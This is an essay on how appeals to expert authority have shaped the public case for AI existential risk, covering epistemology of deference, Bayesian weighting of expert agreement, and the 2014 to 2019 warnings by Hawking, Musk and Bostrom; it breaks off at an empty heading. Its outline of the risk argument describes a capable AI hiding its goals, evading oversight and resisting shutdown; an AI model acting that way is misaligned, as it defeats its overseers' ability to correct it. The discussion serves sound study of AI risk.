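# Arguments from authority in the public case for AI risk, and their effect on the field's credibility

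## When an expert's word is evidence

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, institutes and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of the public case for taking existential risk seriously has relied on the beliefs of famous scientists and entrepreneurs, signatories of open letters, researchers who answer surveys, and heads of the companies that build AI systems. These appeals are arguments from authority, which support a claim by saying who believes it without giving their reasons. Critics say that relying on them has damaged the field's credibility, meaning the degree to which an audience regards a source as competent, honest and free of distorting interests. Defenders reply that most listeners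 have few other ways to judge the claim.

Few people outside the field can check the case for AI risk, since doing so takes time and some knowledge of how AI systems learn. But someone who hears only that famous people believe it hasn't heard the case itself, and learns at best that one exists and that some able people found it convincing.

### The argument behind the names

A technical argument consists of reasons and evidence about how AI systems work or behave, which a listener can assess without knowing who gave them. In outline, the technical argument for AI risk is that companies are building systems that plan and act with growing skill, and that such systems may come to outdo people at most intellectual work. Developers train a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing out its goals by hand, so the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones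 they intended. Whatever its goals are, a system will usually be better able to achieve them if it keeps running and controls more resources, a prediction researchers call instrumental convergence. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would then have reason to conceal them and resist correction, and people might discover the mistake too late to undo it.

The same elements appear in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an international review of the science. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, people could lose control of systems that learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but experts differ widely on how likely this is.

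Many people with relevant training doubt some step in the argument for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about a tenth of the people on the survey's mailing list. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Experts differ even more on P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field cites 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

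### Why laypeople defer

Deference means adopting another person's view because one trusts their judgement. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that rationality often requires deference, although it looks like a lapse on Kant's model, which made "think for oneself" a rule for avoiding error. Hardwig observed that he believed many things, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He did have good reasons to think that somebody else had good reasons to believe them. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

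Scientists also rely on the word of other experts. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The experimenters could not have made the theoretical revisions that their results might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Educated people therefore defer to authority too, including an AI researcher who relies on a colleague's measurements.

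Hardwig concluded from this that a layperson may put objections to an expert but must let the expert decide whether they are any good. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann goes further. His Preemption View holds that a layperson who learns what an authority believes should stop using her own reasoning on the matter as evidence at all. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes and criticises the passage in which he says this.

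Neither position helps much with AI risk, where the authorities disagree. Hardwig granted that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson can only suspend belief or decide on an admittedly nonrational basis.

Hardwig denied that an expert's belief is evidence for the claim itself. In his view, it shows only that the expert knows what she is talking about, and the case for the claim is no stronger when a layperson learns that she accepts it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used "evidence" in its ordinary probabilistic sense, in which an expert's belief is evidence for a claim if the expert would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false. If the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1, the expert's opinion is worthless as evidence, and if it is 100, the opinion is nearly decisive for most purposes. Goldman's usage seems better for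 a listener who will never see the underlying reasons, because it allows an expert's word to be worth a lot, a little or nothing.

An expert's word may be weak evidence on some questions. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This is too sweeping as a claim about all expertise, since mechanics who cannot mend cars soon lose their customers. It is more worrying for forecasts about technology that nobody has built yet, where mistakes can go uncorrected for decades.

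### Choosing between experts

Goldman asked what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other, and named five places to look:

- the arguments that the experts offer for their own views and against each other's;
- the number of other experts who agree with each;
- credentials, and other appraisals of the experts by third parties;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

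A novice who cannot follow the arguments in a debate may still learn something from it. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other repeatedly has no answer, the first probably knows more. Goldman himself called this a delicate matter, because a practised debater can look better informed than she is.

Interests are easier to find out about. His example comes from economic studies of new cancer drugs, where 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the AI case, interests can bias experts in more than one direction. A company may gain from talk of how powerful its products are or lose from talk of regulating them, and a safety institute's funding depends on its funders believing there is a danger.

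Goldman thought that track records might be the best source of evidence of expertise. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. A run of such successes shows expertise even to people who have none. Existential risk is especially poorly suited to this test, because if the prediction comes true there may be nobody left to check it, and if nothing has happened by a given year the forecaster can say that the danger is still ahead.

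The track records collected so far on nearer questions give a listener little basis for choosing between forecasters who are worried about existential risk and those who are calm. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant domain and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and participants'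 accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects more generally that applying Goldman's criteria well takes the very expertise the novice lacks. He accepts that the criteria are right and that people use something like them. But industry spokesmen can out-argue honest scientists, and a dissenter can always cite other supposed experts. In Levy's view, the criteria let people extend their existing trust to new sources, which helps those who already trust the right sources but does little for anyone else. This seems right about hard cases, but in easier ones a listener needs no special training to notice that a quoted authority works in an unrelated field.

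Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats an appeal to expert opinion as defeasible, meaning that it stands provisionally until someone asks a question its proponent cannot answer. He lists six such questions: How credible is this person as an expert? Is she an expert in the field the claim belongs to? What exactly did she assert? Is she personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Is her assertion based on evidence?

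For a headline such as "Nobel laureate warns that AI could end humanity", the second question is whether the prize was for anything relevant. The third, which is easy to forget, is what the laureate actually claimed. "Could" may mean one chance in two or one in ten thousand, and the laureate may have been talking about a distant possibility or about next year's products. Walton also warns of a halo effect around authorities, which makes people reluctant to question them and makes those who do look presumptuous. An earlier version of his list explicitly included whether the speaker was a real expert or merely a celebrity.

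### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Walton's question about the right field has no settled answer for AI risk. Machine learning, the study of systems that learn from data, is the natural candidate because its researchers know what current systems can do and how training shapes them. But many of them have never studied the argument about risk. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 33% answered the same way about the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts.

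Ignorance about the risk could easily be a result of the lack of worry rather than its cause, since people who find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They knew more than the others about AI risk but somewhat less about the harder machine-learning concepts.

Forecasters, philosophers and computer security specialists can each help assess the argument for AI risk, but none of their skills covers all of it. Forecasters know how to estimate the probability of uncertain events and how often such estimates are wrong. They may, however, know little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament and was more concerned about AI than most, writes in *The Extinction Tournament* that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning,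 though he had contact with only a small fraction of the participants. Philosophers can examine what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Security specialists have long experience of systems that fail under deliberate attack, which is relevant to whether people could contain an AI that was trying to escape.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, considers how much weight to give Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who did much of the founding work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI, while LeCun is not. All three backed neural networks through years when most of the field did not, and they turned out to be right. But they chose the approach partly because it resembled the brain, which in the essay's view is probably not why it works, and like nearly everybody else they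 failed to foresee how fast it would advance. The essay concludes that the subject has "no real experts", at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb would do. It recommends giving the three more weight than most other sources, but giving any single person less weight than on an ordinary scientific question. That is a sensible compromise, and it means treating their opinions as evidence with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

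### When the argument makes its author irrelevant

People who work on AI risk have their own reasons for distrusting appeals to authority. The best-known statement of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, a listener will reasonably believe the geologist. But if both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, and the listener can follow them, the geologist's advantage nearly vanishes. By contrast, if one of two speakers has a much better argument, learning that their credentials are equal does nothing to close the gap between them.

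Yudkowsky explained the asymmetry by the order of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and experts form their beliefs in response to the arguments. Expert belief is connected to the truth only by way of the arguments, so somebody who already has the arguments in full gains nothing more from the belief:

P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

His analogy is a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they know the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90%, and also learning that it is night doesn't change that estimate. Probability theorists say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

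Yudkowsky acknowledged that the equation holds exactly only for a listener who has the whole argument and can judge every step. Some reliance on authority always remains, because a leading authority is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step may take intuitions that come from thirty years' practice. The first commenter on the essay added that full technical cases rarely reach an audience able to follow them, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. The reply was that this is true, but that people still give authority too much weight when they can partly evaluate the arguments. A reader writing in 2024 thought the opposite mistake had become common, with audiences overrating their own understanding and popular cranks explaining themselves better than experts do. Yudkowsky named global warming as a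 subject on which people will do better by trying to decide which authority to trust than by trying to check the evidence themselves.

A layperson can probably check only part of the argument for AI risk. Its outline fits in a paragraph and needs no mathematics, so an attentive layperson can see where it might fail. But they can't easily assess the technical evidence that determines whether it does fail there. An expert's word is therefore still evidence for them, mostly about particular steps.

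### Five experts or one

Campaigns often present several experts together. A consensus message tells an audience how many experts agree on a claim, which encourages people to judge the claim by that number. How much weight the number deserves depends on the experts' independence, meaning how far they reached their views without relying on each other or on the same source.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener gives a claim about AI a 1% probability, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then hears that an expert believes it. Experts of this kind would believe the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and her odds rise to 3 to 99, or about 3%. If four more equally reliable experts reached the same view independently, each would triple her odds again, bringing them to 243 to 99, or about 71%. If all five took their view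 from one source, they should count as one expert, and her estimate should stay at about 3%.

| What the listener hears | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One expert in favour | 3 | 3% |
| Five in favour, independent | 243 | 71% |
| Five in favour, all relying on one source | 3 | 3% |
| Five in favour, each after the first adding a ratio of only 1.5 | 15.2 | 13% |
| Five in favour and five against, all independent | 7.6 | 7% |

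The last row uses the same invented experts, whose disbelief has a likelihood ratio of 40% to 80%, or one half. A listener who hears only from the five who agree will end up at 71%, but she would end up at 7% if she heard from all ten. She would also end up at 7% if five experts all agreed but each one's agreement had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which may be more realistic for a subject without established experts.

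Goldman proved the general point. For two experts X and Y and a claim H, the combined likelihood ratio is the product of two terms:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

If Y is X's disciple and believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the bracket cancels out. Somebody who follows X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right, also adds no evidence. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree with X had X been wrong.

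This makes the condition less demanding than it sounds. An AI researcher's agreement can still count as additional evidence even if she first met the argument in someone else's book, as long as she looked for flaws and would probably have rejected the argument if it were bad. How much of the agreement among people who work on AI risk comes from such scrutiny, and how much from deference, is an empirical question.

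Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail in practice because a listener who knows nothing about X may learn something from the fact that careful people have chosen to follow X, even if they then repeat whatever X thinks. But their choice is evidence of X's reliability, which is a reason to raise the first likelihood ratio once, not to multiply by 3 for every follower. Levy argues that scientists properly depend on each other all the time, and that an outsider can hardly tell healthy reliance from herding. Climate contrarians exploit this when they dismiss a real consensus as groupthink. Anyone who dismisses warnings about AI as the product of one small circle should provide the same evidence we would ask of climate contrarians.

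### Three audiences

Whether arguments from authority have damaged the field's credibility depends on the audience. The public, AI researchers and policymakers differ in what they can check, and a famous signature that impresses one group may irritate another.

Members of the public mostly cannot test the argument, so they judge the speaker. Hardwig noticed that charges of bias or bad faith do more damage with laypeople than among peers. Peers will detect a colleague's bias because they can examine her arguments, but a layperson who suspects bias has nothing else to examine and may reasonably refuse to defer. A financial interest or an exaggerated quotation can therefore discredit a correct warning in the public's eyes.

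AI researchers can follow much of the technical argument, and if Yudkowsky is right, a famous name should have little effect on their views once they have done so. Field's figures suggest that many have not yet followed the argument, and they may have encountered only the names. An appeal to someone outside the discipline could then discourage them from reading further. Field reports that the roughly 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 preferred material by other machine-learning researchers that was more technical and less philosophical.

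Policymakers cannot check the argument either, but unlike the public they can choose and question their advisers. Walton describes interviews in which Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers explained how they judged whether a researcher was trustworthy. They looked for integrity, for competence, which included some understanding of how government works, and for "benevolence", by which they meant commitment to the policy reform agenda. An expert can therefore lose credibility with them by being unhelpful, even without being wrong.

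The *International AI Safety Report* attempts to organise expert judgement for this audience. Bengio and colleagues report that twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, and that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over its content. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (updated 2026) notes, so an official can accept its account of the evidence without endorsing any policy programme.

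## Warnings from famous people outside AI research, 2014 to 2019

Some of the people who built the first computers expected machines to take over. Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, wrote in the early 1950s that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He called the rapid improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might lead to human extinction.

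### From an article to a headline

In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking signed a short article about AI with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell, who is at Berkeley, co-wrote the field's classic textbook. Tegmark had "rallied" Hawking and others to give the warning, according to The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest*. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes the article as the first project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he was then founding. The four signatures were therefore not independent judgements, although each man could have refused to sign.

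Their article, *Stephen Hawking*, appeared in The Independent on 1 May. They pointed to rapid progress and heavy investment in AI, and argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. A machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design, as Good had realised. It might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand, so its long-term effect would depend on whether people could control it at all. The four also thought that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and they asked for more research on how to get the benefits and avoid the risks.

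A careful reader could learn from the article why very capable machines might be possible and why they would be powerful. The article does not explain why such a machine would act against people, because it does not discuss the machine's goals. Russell gave that explanation elsewhere, writing that the danger comes from combining great capability with values that do not match ours.

The authors' expertise also covered different parts of the case. Physicists are well placed to say what physical law permits, but only Russell had professional knowledge of how AI systems work. The Independent's editors put Hawking's name alone in the headline, mentioned "a group of leading scientists" beneath it, and left Russell's credentials to a note at the foot of the page. The note gave Tegmark's post at MIT and the title of his book, but left out his part in the Future of Life Institute, which the article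 named as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem. *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (Cameron, 2014) recounts that the Huffington Post had run the piece in April as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines".

Other writers then retold the article. In *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence*, Renstrom introduced it as Hawking's and told readers that he was "warning us against developing artificial intelligence". The four people who wrote it had instead asked for safety research.

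Hawking returned to the subject that December, when a BBC interviewer asked him about the new software that helped him to communicate and he replied that developing full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, gives his reasoning in two sentences: AI would redesign itself ever faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. It does not include his earlier argument from physics or his call for research. The reporter balanced Hawking with Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was betting that AI would be a positive force. But Carpenter's view of what might happen was closer to Hawking's than this contrast suggests, because he expected full AI within a few decades and said that we can't know whether it would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

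City AM's *Stephen Hawking* opened its account of the interview with a "robot revolution", though Hawking's quoted warning had not mentioned robots. By this stage a reader could learn that a famous physicist was afraid of AI, and perhaps that AI might improve itself. *Is Stephen Hawking right*, a reply published in The Conversation the same month, said the issue deserved a quick response because somebody so "high profile, able and credible" had raised it. Hawking's fame led even people who doubted his answer to consider the question.

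### "Superintelligence" and its famous readers

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had published the full argument in *Superintelligence* earlier in 2014, before the BBC interview. The book was dense but became a best-seller. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for the *New Yorker*, judged that its contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed at the margins of academic life. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit regarded it as important. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it for the academic journal *Futures*.

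Most people heard of the book's thesis secondhand. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a remark recorded in Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype*. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended the book, and said in a talk in China that he could not see how people failed to recognise the size of the challenge.

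These recommendations were more useful than the remark about demons, because anyone who followed them would find several hundred pages of reasons in Bostrom's book. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell similarly credited the book's impact to its clear explanation rather than to the polls of researchers it cited. But probably few people who saw a headline about Musk went on to read the book. Khatchadourian observed that the dispute took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and that both sides came across as caricatures.

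### The objections

Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous writer who expected AI to bring abundance, answered Hawking within days of the article in The Independent. The writer called any fear of human-level AI the "Hawking fallacy", arguing that a superintelligent being would be rational and that a rational being would have no wish to harm us. The writer chose Hawking's name as a lasting warning against prejudice. Cameron found the idea of benevolent AI appealing but replied that hoping for it doesn't make it likely. She called the label "spiteful and unnecessary". The label also doesn't name a fallacy, since Singularity Utopia identified no faulty step in Hawking's reasoning. One of the main disputes between the two sides is whether intelligence brings good intentions.

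Ryan Calo, an expert on robotics law at the University of Washington, objected to the speakers' qualifications. According to The Irish Times (2017), he wrote that nothing in the current literature suggested that AI could fully model even a lower mammal's intelligence. He thought this explained why predictions of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had "no formal training in the field". Applied strictly, this standard would also have excluded Calo, who was a lawyer. More importantly, the AI researcher Stuart Russell had been giving the same warning for years.

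In the most detailed of these replies, *Apocalyptomania* (2017), the philosopher Don Howard argued that people are very bad at forecasting technology. He cited a 1937 report to President Roosevelt that missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, though the scientific basis for nearly all of them already existed. This example counts at least as much against confident reassurance, because the report missed enormous changes. Howard also believed that companies were building only specialised systems and that nobody was trying to build a general one. But DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, already described its aim as to "solve intelligence", and companies have since built general-purpose language models, contrary to his forecast.

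Howard's objection to the logic of the warnings has lasted better. He argued that if we treat extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every benefit, and we would have to give up all innovation. Anyone who argues from a tiny probability of disaster needs to answer this objection, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the probability is substantial. Howard also worried that talk of apocalypse distracted people from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance.

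Howard complained that those who gave the warning rarely spelled out the argument, so he reconstructed it himself. In his version, AI outstrips human intelligence and then decides that people are pets, expendable, or a threat to be exterminated. This resembles a film plot, and it leaves out the more mundane possibility that a system harms people while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Howard, a professional philosopher who set out to rebut the celebrities, was still addressing their version of the argument three years after Bostrom's book appeared.

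Several AI researchers also dismissed the warnings. Michael Littman of Brown University rejected "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us", in a comment reported in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015). The arguments made by Bostrom and by Hawking and his co-authors did not depend on a machine waking up. Khatchadourian reported other dismissals. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought the whole debate was really about religion.

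### The researchers' rules of thumb

Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019) describes eight rules of thumb that lead machine-learning researchers to dismiss existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. People use such rules because they don't have time to examine every alarming claim. Krueger posted the list on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety. He thought researchers ought to listen if somebody they respected made them a good case, but he was less sure they owed it any attention if they had "only seen a few headlines about Elon".

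The first rule discounts the alarm because outsiders, not experts, are raising it. This is a reasonable filter, similar to Walton's question about whether an authority works in the right field. If everybody who builds bridges thinks a bridge is safe, a physicist who has never built one and disagrees is probably wrong. But the rule assumes that no insider shares the concern, which was already untrue in 2014. It also assumes that people who are good at building current AI systems are good at predicting future ones.

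Another rule discounts the warning because past prophets of technological doom were wrong. Their record justifies starting from a low probability. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical forum essay, makes the stronger claim that the base rate of human extinction is zero and any estimate should start there, though it concedes that this is only mild comfort. Starting at exactly zero is a mistake, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so no evidence could ever raise the estimate. Our record of survival is also less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe human extinction. Confident experts have a poor record too. Russell liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

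The resemblance to science fiction is a weaker reason for doubt. Writers choose plots to entertain, so a scenario taken from a film deserves suspicion. But novelists have imagined nearly every technology, including ones that now exist, and Turing and Good did not get their arguments from films. Campaigners still made it easier to doubt the risk on these grounds. Hawking and his co-authors began with the film *Transcendence*, if only to say that it would be a mistake to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction.

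A fourth rule, which concerns the lack of a concrete account of how the disaster would happen, seems the best of the eight. The rule requires a technical argument, and people who knew only the BBC interview or Musk's remark about demons could rightly say they had not heard one. Bostrom offered far more detail, so researchers needed to read him before applying the rule to the whole case rather than just to its famous spokesmen.

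One of Krueger's readers saw two objections in the complaint that nobody can test the claim. The first is that good research is hard without quick feedback on whether an idea works, which had kept the reader out of AI safety for years. The second is that nobody should believe a claim until someone has verified it, and this objection fails when the only decisive test would be the disaster itself.

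The remaining rules are that the prediction is too extreme, that it is too far off, and that it conflicts with a researcher's own experience of systems as "dumb as doorknobs". In 2019 that experience was good evidence about current systems but weaker evidence about their successors, such as the Olympiad medallists of 2025. Distance in time is a reason to wait only if the necessary research will take less time than the technology.

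The eight rules overlap, so failing all of them is weaker evidence against a claim than it sounds. The claim that machines will outwit their makers seems extreme, resembles science fiction and conflicts with a programmer's daily experience, all because it describes something unlike any present technology. Counting these as separate objections would be the same mistake as counting five experts who share one source as five independent experts.

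Krueger wrote the rules from the perspective of someone who barely knew the arguments. A senior safety researcher complained that some were deliberate strawmen and that the list mostly put people off the discussion. Another, who knew the arguments well, still found six of the eight rules compelling. The two exceptions, the rules about outsiders and science fiction, depend most on who gave the warning and how.

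### A list of worried researchers

By then the field had answered the charge that only outsiders were worried. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his widely read blog, Slate Star Codex, in May 2015. He recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk did, he wrote, people said that only real experts counted. Journalists kept quoting the same few unworried researchers, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, so Alexander compiled a list of researchers who were concerned.

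He chose ten living researchers, all well-cited professors or respected industry scientists, and added Turing and Good. The list began with Russell and included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; David McAllester, who had called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario"; and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward.

A list of names is a fair reply to the claim that no expert is worried, since a single name refutes it. But Alexander's list doesn't show how common the worry is, because he selected people for holding strong views of a certain kind. He accused journalists of cherry-picking and did the same himself, though openly. His criteria also admitted people who expected superintelligence soon, whether or not they feared it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Sutton thought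 it inevitable that "conventional humans will be less important". Someone compiled a replacement list in 2016, partly because Sutton regarded worry about AI risk as prejudice in favour of biological life.

One commenter pointed out that people who expect great things from AI are more likely to become AI researchers, much as optimists about life on Mars may be drawn to astrophysics. Alexander answered that critics who rejected researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant would have "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically possible, but a critic who accepts it can no longer settle the matter by citing calm AI researchers and has to turn to the arguments.

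Alexander had answered one appeal to authority with a better one. The more informative part of his essay reports the supposed sceptics' fuller views. LeCun thought an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, but still wanted precautionary measures and ethics panels. Eric Horvitz, then head of Microsoft Research's main laboratory, thought the stakes were high enough to justify work on even a small chance of disaster. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary research and that neither wanted a ban. They disagreed about whether AI might improve so suddenly that people would have no time to react. Newspaper readers would have learned little of this from the quotations about Frankenstein and Mars.

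Within days, Krakovna (2015) promoted the list on the Future of Life Institute's website in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, as an answer to the media's "relentless" focus on Musk, Hawking and Gates. Calo still repeated the complaint two years later.

### The cost of raising the subject

Public statements may also have understated how many researchers were worried. Russell reported that senior people who had never publicly expressed concern were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision on Alexander's list, prefaced his views by saying that they could risk his standing in "the proper scientific circles to which I hope I belong(!)".

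A researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory later said that raising AI risk with colleagues was a faux pas, even over lunch. The topic distracted people from their work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as one of "those LessWrong people", after the internet forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Others in the field have said that people whose income, status and sense of purpose come from AI research may hear the argument as an accusation.

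Researchers also had a historical reason to be reticent. In 2013, LeCun complained that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", meaning that exaggerated promises had led to disappointment and funding cuts. From this point of view, a prediction that AI will soon be powerful enough to destroy us is more hype.

These anecdotes come mostly from people who wanted the field to worry more, and they can't show how many researchers kept quiet. They do suggest that a researcher's silence is only weak evidence that the researcher wasn't worried. The famous warnings could have made it easier or harder for researchers to speak up. Hawking made the subject easier to mention, but Musk's language gave researchers something to be embarrassed by. A writer in *Slate* argued at the time that talk of demons might hinder the collaboration between scientists and policymakers that Musk wanted.

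### Attention, money and recruits

The warnings drew attention. On Twitter, the risks people associated with AI became mostly existential after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk made his remark at MIT and Hawking gave his interview. No AI disaster had occurred, so the cause was public statements by well-known figures. The Wall Street Journal's *When Machines Run Amok* (2017) found that the idea had more credence than a few years earlier, partly because of Tegmark.

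Participants disagree about whose warnings had more effect. Tegmark thinks the article he wrote with Hawking "helped ignite the public debate". Someone who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley that studies AI risk, remembered the article's effect as negligible and Musk's as huge. But Musk was reacting to *Superintelligence*, a long and careful book, which deserves part of the credit for his effect.

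Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute as research grants. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift equalled about five years of their combined budgets. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* describes the later launch of a £10 million research centre in Cambridge, where Hawking spoke, though his presence doesn't show that his warnings had raised the funds.

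Recruits came mainly through meetings. Tegmark and his colleagues held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which produced an open letter on research priorities, and a second at Asilomar in California two years later. They wanted researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects that could start at once. LeCun, Ng and Calo came to Asilomar, as did Bostrom, Russell and Musk. Coming did not mean they agreed, and Calo made his remark about formal training seven months later, but sceptics who had mocked the headlines were willing to spend several days discussing the problem with people who took it seriously.

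Musk's fear of AI also led him to help found OpenAI, which he and the investor Sam Altman announced in December 2015 with the aim of spreading the technology's benefits as widely as possible. Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open*, which the Future of Life Institute republished, compared this plan to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon. OpenAI later became a leading developer of the systems Musk had warned about.

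## Open letters and signed statements

The open letter from the Puerto Rico conference was the first of four signed statements that did much to shape the public argument about AI risk. In each case a non-profit organisation wrote the text and invited others to sign it. Most signers do not help write the text. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote its 2023 letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signers learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

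Organisers who want a wide range of people to sign a letter must leave out claims that some of them would reject. Suppose a letter makes five claims, and 80% of the experts approached accept each one. If their views on the claims are independent, only about 33% (0.8^5) will accept all five, whereas 80% would accept a letter with only one of the claims. Opinions on related claims tend to be correlated, so the loss is usually smaller, but adding a claim can never increase the number of people who accept the whole text.

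### Four texts

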